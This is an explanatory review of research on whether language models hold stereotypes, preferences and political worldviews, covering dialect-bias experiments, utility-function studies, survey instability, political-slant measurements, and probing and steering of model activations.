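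Greenwald and two co-authors replied in 2015 that even the lower figure could matter a great deal, because small effects add up when they apply to many people, or to the same person many times. Oswald's team said the societal significance of such effects was unknown. On either estimate, a score poorly predicts what a particular person will do.

A single chatbot makes decisions about millions of people, so even a slight bias could do widespread harm. But we can't infer from the correlations found in people how strongly a chatbot's word pairings predict its decisions. Bai and colleagues found a relationship between the two in GPT-4, though the model's own word list was in its context when it decided.

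### Letting the model reason first

Apsel and Jones asked whether a model still reproduces a stereotype when it can reason before answering. They used Bai and colleagues' pairing test, which is scored from −1 to 1, on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They ran the test 50 times for each combination of stereotype, model and condition.

They tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and on. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no such setting, so they compared it with o3, a separate reasoning model. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to think step by step. The table gives scores without reasoning, then with it.

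| Stereotype | GPT-4.1, then o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 0.413 → 0.130 | 0.589 → 0.181 | 0.519 → 0.491 | 0.462 → 0.461 |
| Race and guilt | 0.998 → 0.094 | 0.978 → 0.160 | 0.998 → 0.998 | 0.989 → 0.989 |
| Gender and careers | 0.989 → 0.225 | 0.995 → 0.028 | 0.813 → 0.691 | 0.508 → 0.465 |
| Skin tone | 0.998 → 0.973 | 0.998 → 0.998 | 0.978 → 0.998 | 0.998 → 0.998 |
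| Age | 0.467 → 0.752 | 0.904 → 0.887 | 0.868 → 0.104 | 0.930 → 0.926 |

The reported reduction of up to 91% matches the OpenAI models' result on race and guilt, but Claude's score on gender and careers fell further, by 97%. Reasoning also made some results worse. The OpenAI score on age rose, and Claude's score on body weight moved from −0.131 to −0.719, a much stronger lean against the usual stereotype.

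The Claude results are the best evidence that reasoning made the difference, because they compare a single model with and without it. The OpenAI results could partly reflect other differences between GPT-4.1 and o3. Llama's lack of change is hard to interpret, because its prompt still told it to write only the word pairs, so it had nowhere to write out any reasoning. Gemini's reasoning could be turned on and off directly, but its results still changed little, except on age.

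A second experiment used words with no social content. The word "cause" is neutral by itself but tends to appear near words for bad things, as in "cause damage", while "restore" tends to appear near words for good ones. Without reasoning, the models as a group tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant terms and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning made no significant difference, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers taught the models about social groups. They leave open whether this steers the answer from the start or suppresses a stereotyped answer later.

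The same weights produce Claude's immediate and reasoned answers, and nothing makes the immediate one more authentic, even though we might take what a person blurts out as their real view. One could equally argue that the reasoned answer is the real one, because we usually hold people to their considered judgements. One problem with this argument is that a reasoning model may recognise the test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did in Lee and Lai's study. Apsel and Jones accept that reasoning models may score lower on this task and still show bias elsewhere.

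Claude Opus 4.1 has learned the stereotype about careers. It reproduces the stereotype when it answers at once, but mostly doesn't when it reasons first. Neither behavior should be treated as the model's real view, because an attitude that changes with a setting is unlikely to be a belief. Auditors should test the setting that people will actually use.

### Decisions about dialect

The best-known evidence that a model's hidden associations affect its decisions comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models tweets in African American English or standard American English, and no prompt mentioned race. One pair of tweets began "I be so happy when I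 wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

Each tweet went into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and the researchers recorded the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. The score for an adjective x is the average, over all pairs of tweets, of

log [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)]

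If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the dialect makes the adjective more likely.

Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since 1933. Yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives when the researchers asked about African Americans by name. Training on human feedback seemed to improve only the adjectives for the named group. On a scale from −2 to 2, their favourability rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For the dialect, favourability went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

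Hofmann and colleagues then tested the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were guilty of first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of the dialect speakers to death and 22.8% of the standard English speakers.

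This is stronger evidence of reliance than a word list, because the matched pairs vary the language while keeping the meaning the same. Further experiments with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors did not adequately explain the results. But a tweet about bad dreams gives no grounds for any verdict, and a model forced to choose may rely on cues that it would ignore if it had real evidence. The experiments also don't show that the negative adjectives cause the harsher verdicts, since the dialect could affect each separately.

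Later studies find the bias in newer models, though it is usually modest. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated standard English more favourably, but most differences were small to moderate. The gaps generally grew when the models rated the dialect and standard English versions together, as they would when comparing candidates. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about 52% on average, though other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the increase.

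Naming the dialect in the side-by-side prompts widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding, but Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect. Both results could hold if developers have trained models to be careful about the words "African American" but not about the name of a dialect.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, also found more bias when they named the dialect than when they only showed it. They gave ten models a pairing task and a decision task covering seven dialects, and all ten showed bias in both. The two tasks usually agreed, but not on friendliness. Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly. The models paired dialect speakers with unfriendly adjectives but followed the human stereotype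 in the decision task. In one scenario, they matched the dialect speaker with a "chatty" new colleague instead of a "distant" one. If the pairings expressed a belief that dialect speakers are unfriendly, the models should have made the opposite decisions.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, give a further reason for caution. They measured the probability of adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or flatmate might use, in ten models with public weights. African American English made negative adjectives more likely, but only slightly (a Cohen's d of about 0.18). The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the baseline effects of trivial differences, such as liking red or blue. In the flatmate prompts, African American English made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, and Nigerian Pidgin did the same for "loud" and "quiet".

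Some of these negative associations may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the dialects. The models associated the most negative adjectives with the dialects whose sentences they rated least probable. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92, but from only four data points, one per dialect. Their study also measures word probabilities rather than decisions, so it is better evidence of which associations models tend to reproduce than of which ones they rely on.

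Training against bias can go wrong. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible replies, to decide which behaviour to reinforce. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models often prefer standard English to matching text in the dialect they call African American Language. The models also agree with human preferences about four percentage points less often, on average, when judging text in that dialect.

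In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in word vectors with bias in systems built on those vectors, which detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation that held for all the tasks and languages. This doesn't contradict the dialect studies, which tested decisions directly. But the presence or absence of bias in word vectors is only weak evidence of whether a system's decisions are biased, so auditors need to test the decisions too.

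### What would count as a belief

The simplest criterion for belief considers only what a model says. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a version from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes a claim if, among other things, it consistently affirms the claim or something close to it when asked directly. By this standard, most of the chatbots in Zhao and colleagues' study don't believe most of the stereotypes they reproduce. But the standard leaves out too much, because it would also clear a model of prejudice if it praised African Americans by name but convicted speakers of their dialect more often.

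*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for an internal state that resembles a belief. Accuracy means such states should generally be right about things we would expect the model to know. This still allows individual false beliefs; otherwise, no prejudice could count as a belief. Coherence means the states should fit together logically, so a model that accepts a claim should reject its denial. Uniformity means the model should represent claims in the same way across subjects. Use means the state has to affect what the model does.

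The dialect studies provide evidence mainly about use, and some about coherence. The models in Kondapally and colleagues' study mostly rated African American English lower on politeness and higher on rudeness, as a coherent opinion would require. After Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely, which looks more like a disturbance in word probabilities than an opinion about anyone. Judging accuracy and uniformity requires evidence about a model's internal states, which adjectives and verdicts don't provide.

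Beliefs are supposed to be true, so it also matters how a model responds to evidence. Suppose a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants who write in African American English, and we suspect it believes they are unreliable. We could add a record of ten years without a missed shift to the applications. If the model does believe this, the gap in scores should shrink, and it should be wider for jobs where reliability matters most. The model should also express the same doubt about reliability when we ask in different ways, or at least make other decisions consistent with that doubt.

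If the gap in scores stays the same whatever the applicant's record and whatever the job, the model is probably associating the dialect directly with lower scores, without holding the suspected belief that its speakers are unreliable. It would still turn those applicants away.

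## Whether separate opinions add up to a worldview

A chatbot could meet these standards for a hundred separate beliefs and still have no worldview, just as a person can have unrelated opinions about strikes, horses and the death penalty. For the opinions to amount to a worldview, they have to stay the same when the questions are reworded, extend to new questions and affect what the model does. Researchers disagree about whether current models have opinions like that, and much of the disagreement comes from how they ask the questions.

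### Fitting one scale to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models do have value systems. They looked for a utility function, which in economics gives every outcome a number such that a person always picks the outcome with the higher number. Only someone whose choices are consistent has a utility function, so looking for one also tests for consistency.

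The team put together 500 short descriptions of states of the world, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They showed the model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. A program fitted provisional utilities to the first answers, selected pairs whose utilities seemed close or that involved rarely tested outcomes, put those to the model, and fitted the utilities again.

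Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the team used a Thurstonian model, which allows for some noise. It treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The chatbot picks x over y whenever a random draw from x's curve is higher than a random draw from y's, which happens with probability

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

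Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 69% of the time, and a fall in poverty over the horse 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 1, and we can match both figures with utilities of 0 for the kayak, 0.5 for the horse and 1.5 for the fall in poverty. These numbers also make a prediction about the remaining pair:

| Pair | Difference in average utility | Predicted share of choices |
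|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 0.5 | 69% |
| Fall in poverty over horse | 1.0 | 84% |
| Fall in poverty over kayak | 1.5 | 93% |

If the model does pick the fall in poverty over the kayak about 93% of the time, a single scale accounts for all its choices. But if it picks the kayak 60% of the time, its choices form a cycle, because it would usually pick the horse over the kayak, the fall in poverty over the horse, and the kayak over the fall in poverty. No utilities can fit this cycle, whatever the variances, because the kayak's average would have to be both higher and lower than that of the fall in poverty.

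Mazeika and colleagues tested the coherence of 23 models. They measured how decisively a model favoured one outcome over another, how often its preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, and how well the fitted utilities predicted comparisons left out of the fit. Larger and more capable models did better on all of these. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, compared with fewer than 1% in the largest models.

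The utilities of larger models were also closer to those of a textbook rational agent. For instance, the value a larger model gave to a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results. Larger models' utilities also resembled each other more, which the team thinks is probably because their training texts overlap.

### What a consistent ranking shows

A program can rank outcomes consistently without having values. If it always picked the outcome that came first alphabetically, it would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The 500 outcomes also range from a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, so nearly everyone would answer many of the pairs the same way. A model could match those answers just by learning which events people call good.

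The same study contains evidence that a ranking may belong to a role rather than to the model as a whole. The team had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden", and computed utilities for each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce quite different preferences depending on the name in the prompt. The ordinary assistant could be another such role, which may not matter much to an auditor, since it is the role users meet. But we can infer little about the other roles from a coherent ranking in one.

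Mazeika and colleagues have decent evidence of stable utilities in two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but every version still forced a choice between two outcomes.

The evidence that the rankings extend to new questions is weaker. A left-out comparison is a new pairing of outcomes already on the scale, so it is easier to predict than an opinion on a new subject. Gambles without stated odds are a better test. Larger models came closer to valuing "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" at the average of their values for each candidate, weighted by that candidate's chances.

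The team tested whether the utilities affect what a model does by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That's some evidence that the utilities don't depend on the "A or B" format. But naming a painting only answers a hypothetical question about preferences. It falls far short of showing that the same ranking would guide a model that books travel or screens job applicants.

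### Forced choices and answer order

The most startling result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. The team asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a ln N + b

If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The rate measured for GPT-4o was roughly the same.

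The formula can turn a small difference in b into a large rate. If a is only 0.1, so that going from ten lives to a hundred barely changes the model's preferences, a gap of 0.23 in b gives the same ten-to-one rate. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether nationality has a large effect on a model's preferences or the number of lives has a very small one.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or a person from another, using 11 countries from the original analysis. It answered on either a four-point scale or a five-point scale that added "No preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time.

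This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call the ranking a deep conviction, but it can be read in two ways. GPT-4o may have no settled view about nationality, in which case the forced choice turns a slight, meaningless lean into a ranking. Or it may have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer, in which case the lean would return in any decision that doesn't allow a tie. A prejudiced person would probably choose "No preference" too. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated something like this, and remark that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

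Varying the number of lives at stake could help separate the two readings. A preference that only breaks ties should disappear when the choice is between ten lives and one, but the exchange rates imply that it doesn't. Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life, and averaged the ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so their results can't settle this. They also retested only the finding about countries, not the general result that larger models make more consistent choices.

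The order of the options can also create a preference. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever one came first. An auditor who always listed the money first would have reported that GPT-4o prefers the money. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both.

The team interprets "always A" as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference when it isn't allowed to say so. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" instead.) They found that the utilities predicted other choices much better after averaging the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. This is a good reason to average but weaker evidence of indifference, because the fit would improve just as much if the models had faint preferences and a stronger bias toward one letter. Averaging would then hide a real preference, since a model that always answers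 "A" gets the same 50% as one with no preference.

### Surveys written for people

Khan and colleagues mainly studied cultural surveys. Researchers often give a chatbot a questionnaire about values and conclude from its answers that it leans towards the culture of, say, the United States. That conclusion is safe only if the answers don't depend on the questionnaire's layout (stability) and if views on a few topics predict views on the rest (extrapolability). Some researchers also assume that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a chosen country would (steerability). The team tested all three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

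The stability test used 180 questions from international opinion polls, such as how important religion is in the respondent's life, each with four possible answers. It reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. All the models changed some of their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often bigger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a country's figure combines many people's answers and so tends to be moderate, while a model that moves one step on a four-point scale shifts by 0.33. Still, reversing the order of the answers shouldn't change an opinion about religion at all.

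They also tested stability in a hiring task, where the models didn't have to state any values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. The researchers varied whether the models compared two letters or rated them separately, whether they gave reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether the model's assigned role was hiring manager, career coach or job applicant. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change and dimension, the ratings shifted by more than chance would easily explain.

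The detailed results suggest that the ratings are unstable, but less uniformly than that total implies. Changing the number of points on the scale moved the ratings by only 0.03 to 0.09 on the study's measure, while changing the role moved them by 0.06 to 0.37. A career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably look for different things in a letter, though Khan and colleagues regard the roles as trivial variations. Asking for reasons also produced some large shifts, but giving a model room to reason isn't a trivial change either, as Claude Opus 4.1's results on gender and careers showed. Ratings for power distance, which concerns the acceptance of hierarchy, barely moved under most of the changes.

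The extrapolability test used a 24-question survey that produces a score on each of the six dimensions. The team divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. An algorithm then grouped the countries, once using all six scores and once using every smaller selection of them. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. With most of them, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups.

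But the survey data from real people showed much the same pattern. If a poor result here ruled out a worldview, it would also rule one out for most nations. The models were playing foreigners throughout, so the test measures how consistent their imitations are and is weak evidence about any views they express as themselves.

In the steerability test, the models answered the 180 poll questions as people from each of the 15 countries. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt, which included sample questions with human answers, reduced this to 1.94. Even then, people from another country were on average a better guide to a country's opinions than a chatbot imitating its people. This matters for replacing survey respondents with chatbots, but it is less relevant to whether a chatbot has a worldview,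 since a model with firm opinions of its own might be hard to steer because of them.

The answers in *Utility Engineering* survived rewording while these did not, but the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues correlated whole rankings, in which large differences, such as that between an asteroid impact and a kayak, count for a lot, and they averaged over repeated answers and both orders of the options. Khan and colleagues looked at contested questions and at styles of cover letter, where the differences are small. A model could easily keep the same overall ranking while reversing most of its close choices. If so, its stable opinions may be largely those that nearly everybody shares, and its opinions on contested questions, which are what people usually mean by a worldview, would be the least stable.

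Some stated priorities are stable, however. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked models what an AI system needs to function well and grouped the answers into six themes, including ethics, performance and agency. Each model ranked the themes in much the same order every time, and different models largely agreed. In a comparison of 75 models with 376 people, most models ranked the themes in the same order as the people did, with agency low on the list, though some exaggerated the differences between themes. Lau and colleagues warn that what a model says about good AI may not match what it does. Developers also have good reason to train models on this subject, so the stability may not extend to religion or politics.

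### Descriptions of political figures

People rarely ask chatbots to fill in surveys. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tried to infer political slant from something closer to ordinary use. Their study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

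The researchers first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude had described him as a former contractor who became famous for leaking classified information, and it rated that description neutral.

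The team repeated this for 3,991 people with some political relevance, all born after 1850 and with Wikipedia summaries in the six official languages of the United Nations. They used 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East, and prompted each model in whichever of the six languages it supports. They also tagged the people with positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, using 61 tags in all. A model's slant is the pattern of its average ratings across the tags, relative to the other models. If one model's descriptions of EU supporters average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other models' descriptions average 0.6, that model leans towards the EU by comparison.

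The models' ratings varied with both the prompt language and the developer's region. In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality, multiculturalism and the EU. They were more favourable to China in Chinese, more critical of the West in Russian, and relatively favourable to free-market advocates in Arabic. A developer's region shifted ratings in roughly the same direction as the region's main language, and the two effects added up. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

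Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. These versions date from late 2024 or earlier, and the positions are only relative. Buyl and colleagues don't call any of the models neutral, because they think neutrality itself depends on one's politics.

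Since each model graded its own descriptions, a difference between two models could come from the descriptions or from the grading. If two models both write that an activist "is wanted for inciting secession", but one grades this as neutral and the other as negative, they will get different scores for the same sentence. The team corrected for models or languages that grade more favorably overall, but that doesn't remove grading bias that affects only certain subjects. Having one outside judge grade all the descriptions would at least apply the same bias to all of them.

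The title also claims more than the study measured. Buyl and colleagues did not survey developers about their ideology, and they say they didn't try to identify the causes of the differences they found. They suspect design choices, such as the selection of training text, because answers differ between models from different regions, not only between languages. But a model can have a slant that nobody at the company intended. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *State media control influences large language models* that government control of the media already affects what models write, through their training text.

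The results are mixed evidence of a worldview. If a model's attitude to a dissident depends on the language of the question, it isn't stable in the way a worldview requires. But different developers' models differ even within one language, across ratings of thousands of people, and the slant appears in what they write for users rather than in opinions they were made to give. The study is therefore better evidence of a framing that affects output than most surveys are. It doesn't test whether a model's ratings of some people would predict its ratings of others, or its answers about policy.

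Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o ranks outcomes similarly in seven languages. This is compatible with the result from Buyl and colleagues, who subtracted what the languages had in common and compared only the differences. Such differences are easy to miss when the overall correlation is high.

Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models generate votes and compared them with the votes politicians cast in parliament. The comparison uses a public record to place a model relative to real politicians, although a vote is again a forced choice.

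### When a model's framing moves its readers

A slant can matter to the public even if it isn't part of a worldview. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first Ethnic Studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o with either the model's default framing, a deliberately liberal one or a deliberately conservative one. The participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

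| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 56% of their readers would be more liberal than the average Wikipedia reader, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect. In *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers looked at each group separately. The liberal summaries moved all three groups, while the conservative ones had a clear effect only on conservatives.

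The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o has liberal views and passes them on, because it measures a difference between two texts, and Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline. The result would look the same if Wikipedia's articles on these events leaned slightly to the right of GPT-4o's, wherever either of them stands in absolute terms. GPT-4o also wrote the conservative summaries, which shifted readers' opinions about as far as the default ones did, in the opposite direction. If shifting opinions were a sign of a worldview, GPT-4o would need to have both a liberal and a conservative one. A school textbook can also change what its readers think about strikes, even though it has no beliefs.

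Researchers can supply the slant themselves. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had people talk with a liberal, conservative or unbiased model while making political decisions. Any change in the participants' opinions in such an experiment is evidence about the participants and the slant the researchers chose, not about what a model would say by default.

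Shu and colleagues' most useful evidence on the question of a worldview comes from supplementary analyses of GPT-4o's summaries, which didn't involve readers. The default summaries of many comparable events, such as protests against unions and race riots that targeted Black people, also tended to have a liberal framing, and they kept it when the researchers simplified the instructions. This suggests the framing survives some rewording and extends beyond the original two events. Someone would still have to check whether it extends beyond history, for instance by having GPT-4o mediate a present-day pay dispute and seeing whether it favours the union.

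## Reading concepts from a model's activations

Word lists, surveys and descriptions use only what a model writes. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also record the model's activations and look for concepts in them. This could reveal an association that fine-tuning has kept out of the model's answers, and provide some of the evidence about internal states that Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief require.

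### Why a concept rarely has its own neuron

A neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, and a concept such as "nurse" usually involves many neurons, so it is rarely possible to find the concept by looking for one neuron that responds only to nurses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to papers from 1986 by Geoffrey Hinton and others on representations spread over many units.

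The best-known explanation is superposition, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: "nurse", "France" and "carburettor". It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, with "nurse" at (1, 0), "France" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "carburettor" at (−0.5, −0.87). The activation for a text is the sum of the directions of the features present in it. We read off a feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

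| Features in the text | Activation | Reading for "nurse" | Reading for "France" | Reading for "carburettor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nurse and France | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as zero, the readings in the first row are exactly right. In the second row, the features interfere and each appears at half its strength. In the third, they cancel out, so a text about a French nurse repairing a carburettor gives the same readings as a text with none of these features. These errors are tolerable if such texts are rare. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so they have room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, and the interference between any two can be much smaller than in this example.

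Neither neuron in the example stands for a concept. The first is positive for nurses and negative for both France and carburettors. The neurons that Vig and colleagues found in GPT-2 can therefore help link "nurse" to "she" without representing only gender.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept's direction. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, describe one that read a user's social class from a chatbot's activations. Training one takes four steps:

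1. Collect labelled texts. Here GPT-4 wrote conversations while playing users of different classes.
2. Run the chatbot on each text and record the activation at one layer.
3. Fit a weight for each entry of the activation, so that the weighted sum separates the "upper" texts from the "lower" ones.
4. Measure the accuracy on texts that the probe has not seen.

In the common logistic version, the probability of "upper" is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s = w · a + b, a is the activation, and the probe learns w and b. If w is (2, −1), b is 0 and a is (1.5, 0.5), then s is 2.5 and the probability is about 92%. The list w is also a direction, so a trained probe provides a candidate feature.

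Viégas and Wattenberg's probe distinguished upper from lower class with 97% accuracy in the middle layers, and other probes were about as accurate for gender, age and education. But a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't represent the concept, because a flexible enough classifier can memorise which words go with which label. It would then work on any activations that differ from word to word.

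Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, guard against mistaking a probe's memorisation for information in the activations. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, for instance by tossing a coin for every make of car, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The same words recur in the test texts, so a probe can do well by memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. If a probe scores 97% on social class and 95% on the coin tosses, its success is almost no evidence that the activations contain information about class. If it scores only 55% on the coin tosses, they probably do contain such information, in a form that is easy to read.

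Another check compared a user's own property with other people's. Viégas and Wattenberg put car makes from Kia to Rolls-Royce into two sentences, "I have a … car" and "George told me his friend has a … car". A probe that reacted only to expensive words would give both sentences the same class. They concluded that the chatbot has a model of the user, not just associations between words. The check is good evidence that the probe does more than react to expensive words. But the probe was trained on conversations generated by GPT-4, so its "upper class" label may be closer to GPT-4's stereotype of rich people than to how rich people write.

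### Information that the model uses

A model can contain information that has no effect on its answers. Social class affects people's vocabulary, so a chatbot's activations might reveal a user's class simply because they encode the words. To find out whether the chatbot also treats users differently based on class, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the answers change.

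Steering does this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + ε × direction

A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Viégas and Wattenberg asked the chatbot how to travel from Boston to Hawaii. With the user's class set to "middle", it mentioned direct and connecting flights. When they pushed the activations toward "low", it wrote that there were no direct flights. Flight schedules don't depend on the passenger's income, so this looks like a chatbot giving worse information to someone it represents as poor. But this is only one exchange. A convincing test would repeat the intervention over many questions and compare it with equally large pushes in random directions.

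A probe can't replace this experiment, however accurate it is. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Two networks could give identical outputs for every text we run, but respond differently when we push their activations in a direction that none of those texts did. Any statistic we compute from the texts would be the same for both networks, so we couldn't use it to predict what the push will do.

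A direction that is good for detecting a concept isn't necessarily good for changing it. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregate and conquer* that the direction separating English from Chinese can also make a model translate. The reason isn't obvious, since the languages can be told apart by their characters alone, and the researchers consider the connection between detection and steering an open question. An imprecise direction can also bring in other material. When they used a direction from linear regression to steer a small Llama model from Isaac Newton towards the American football player Cam Newton, the model credited Newton with inventing the baseball in 1876.

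A failed steering attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tried 150 concepts on three small models and found that the useful range of strengths varied greatly with the concept, the prompt, the model and the method. On two of the models, directions from probes needed about 20 times the strength of directions from a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. An auditor who tested only one strength could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model doesn't use a piece of information.

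### Steering toward 512 concepts

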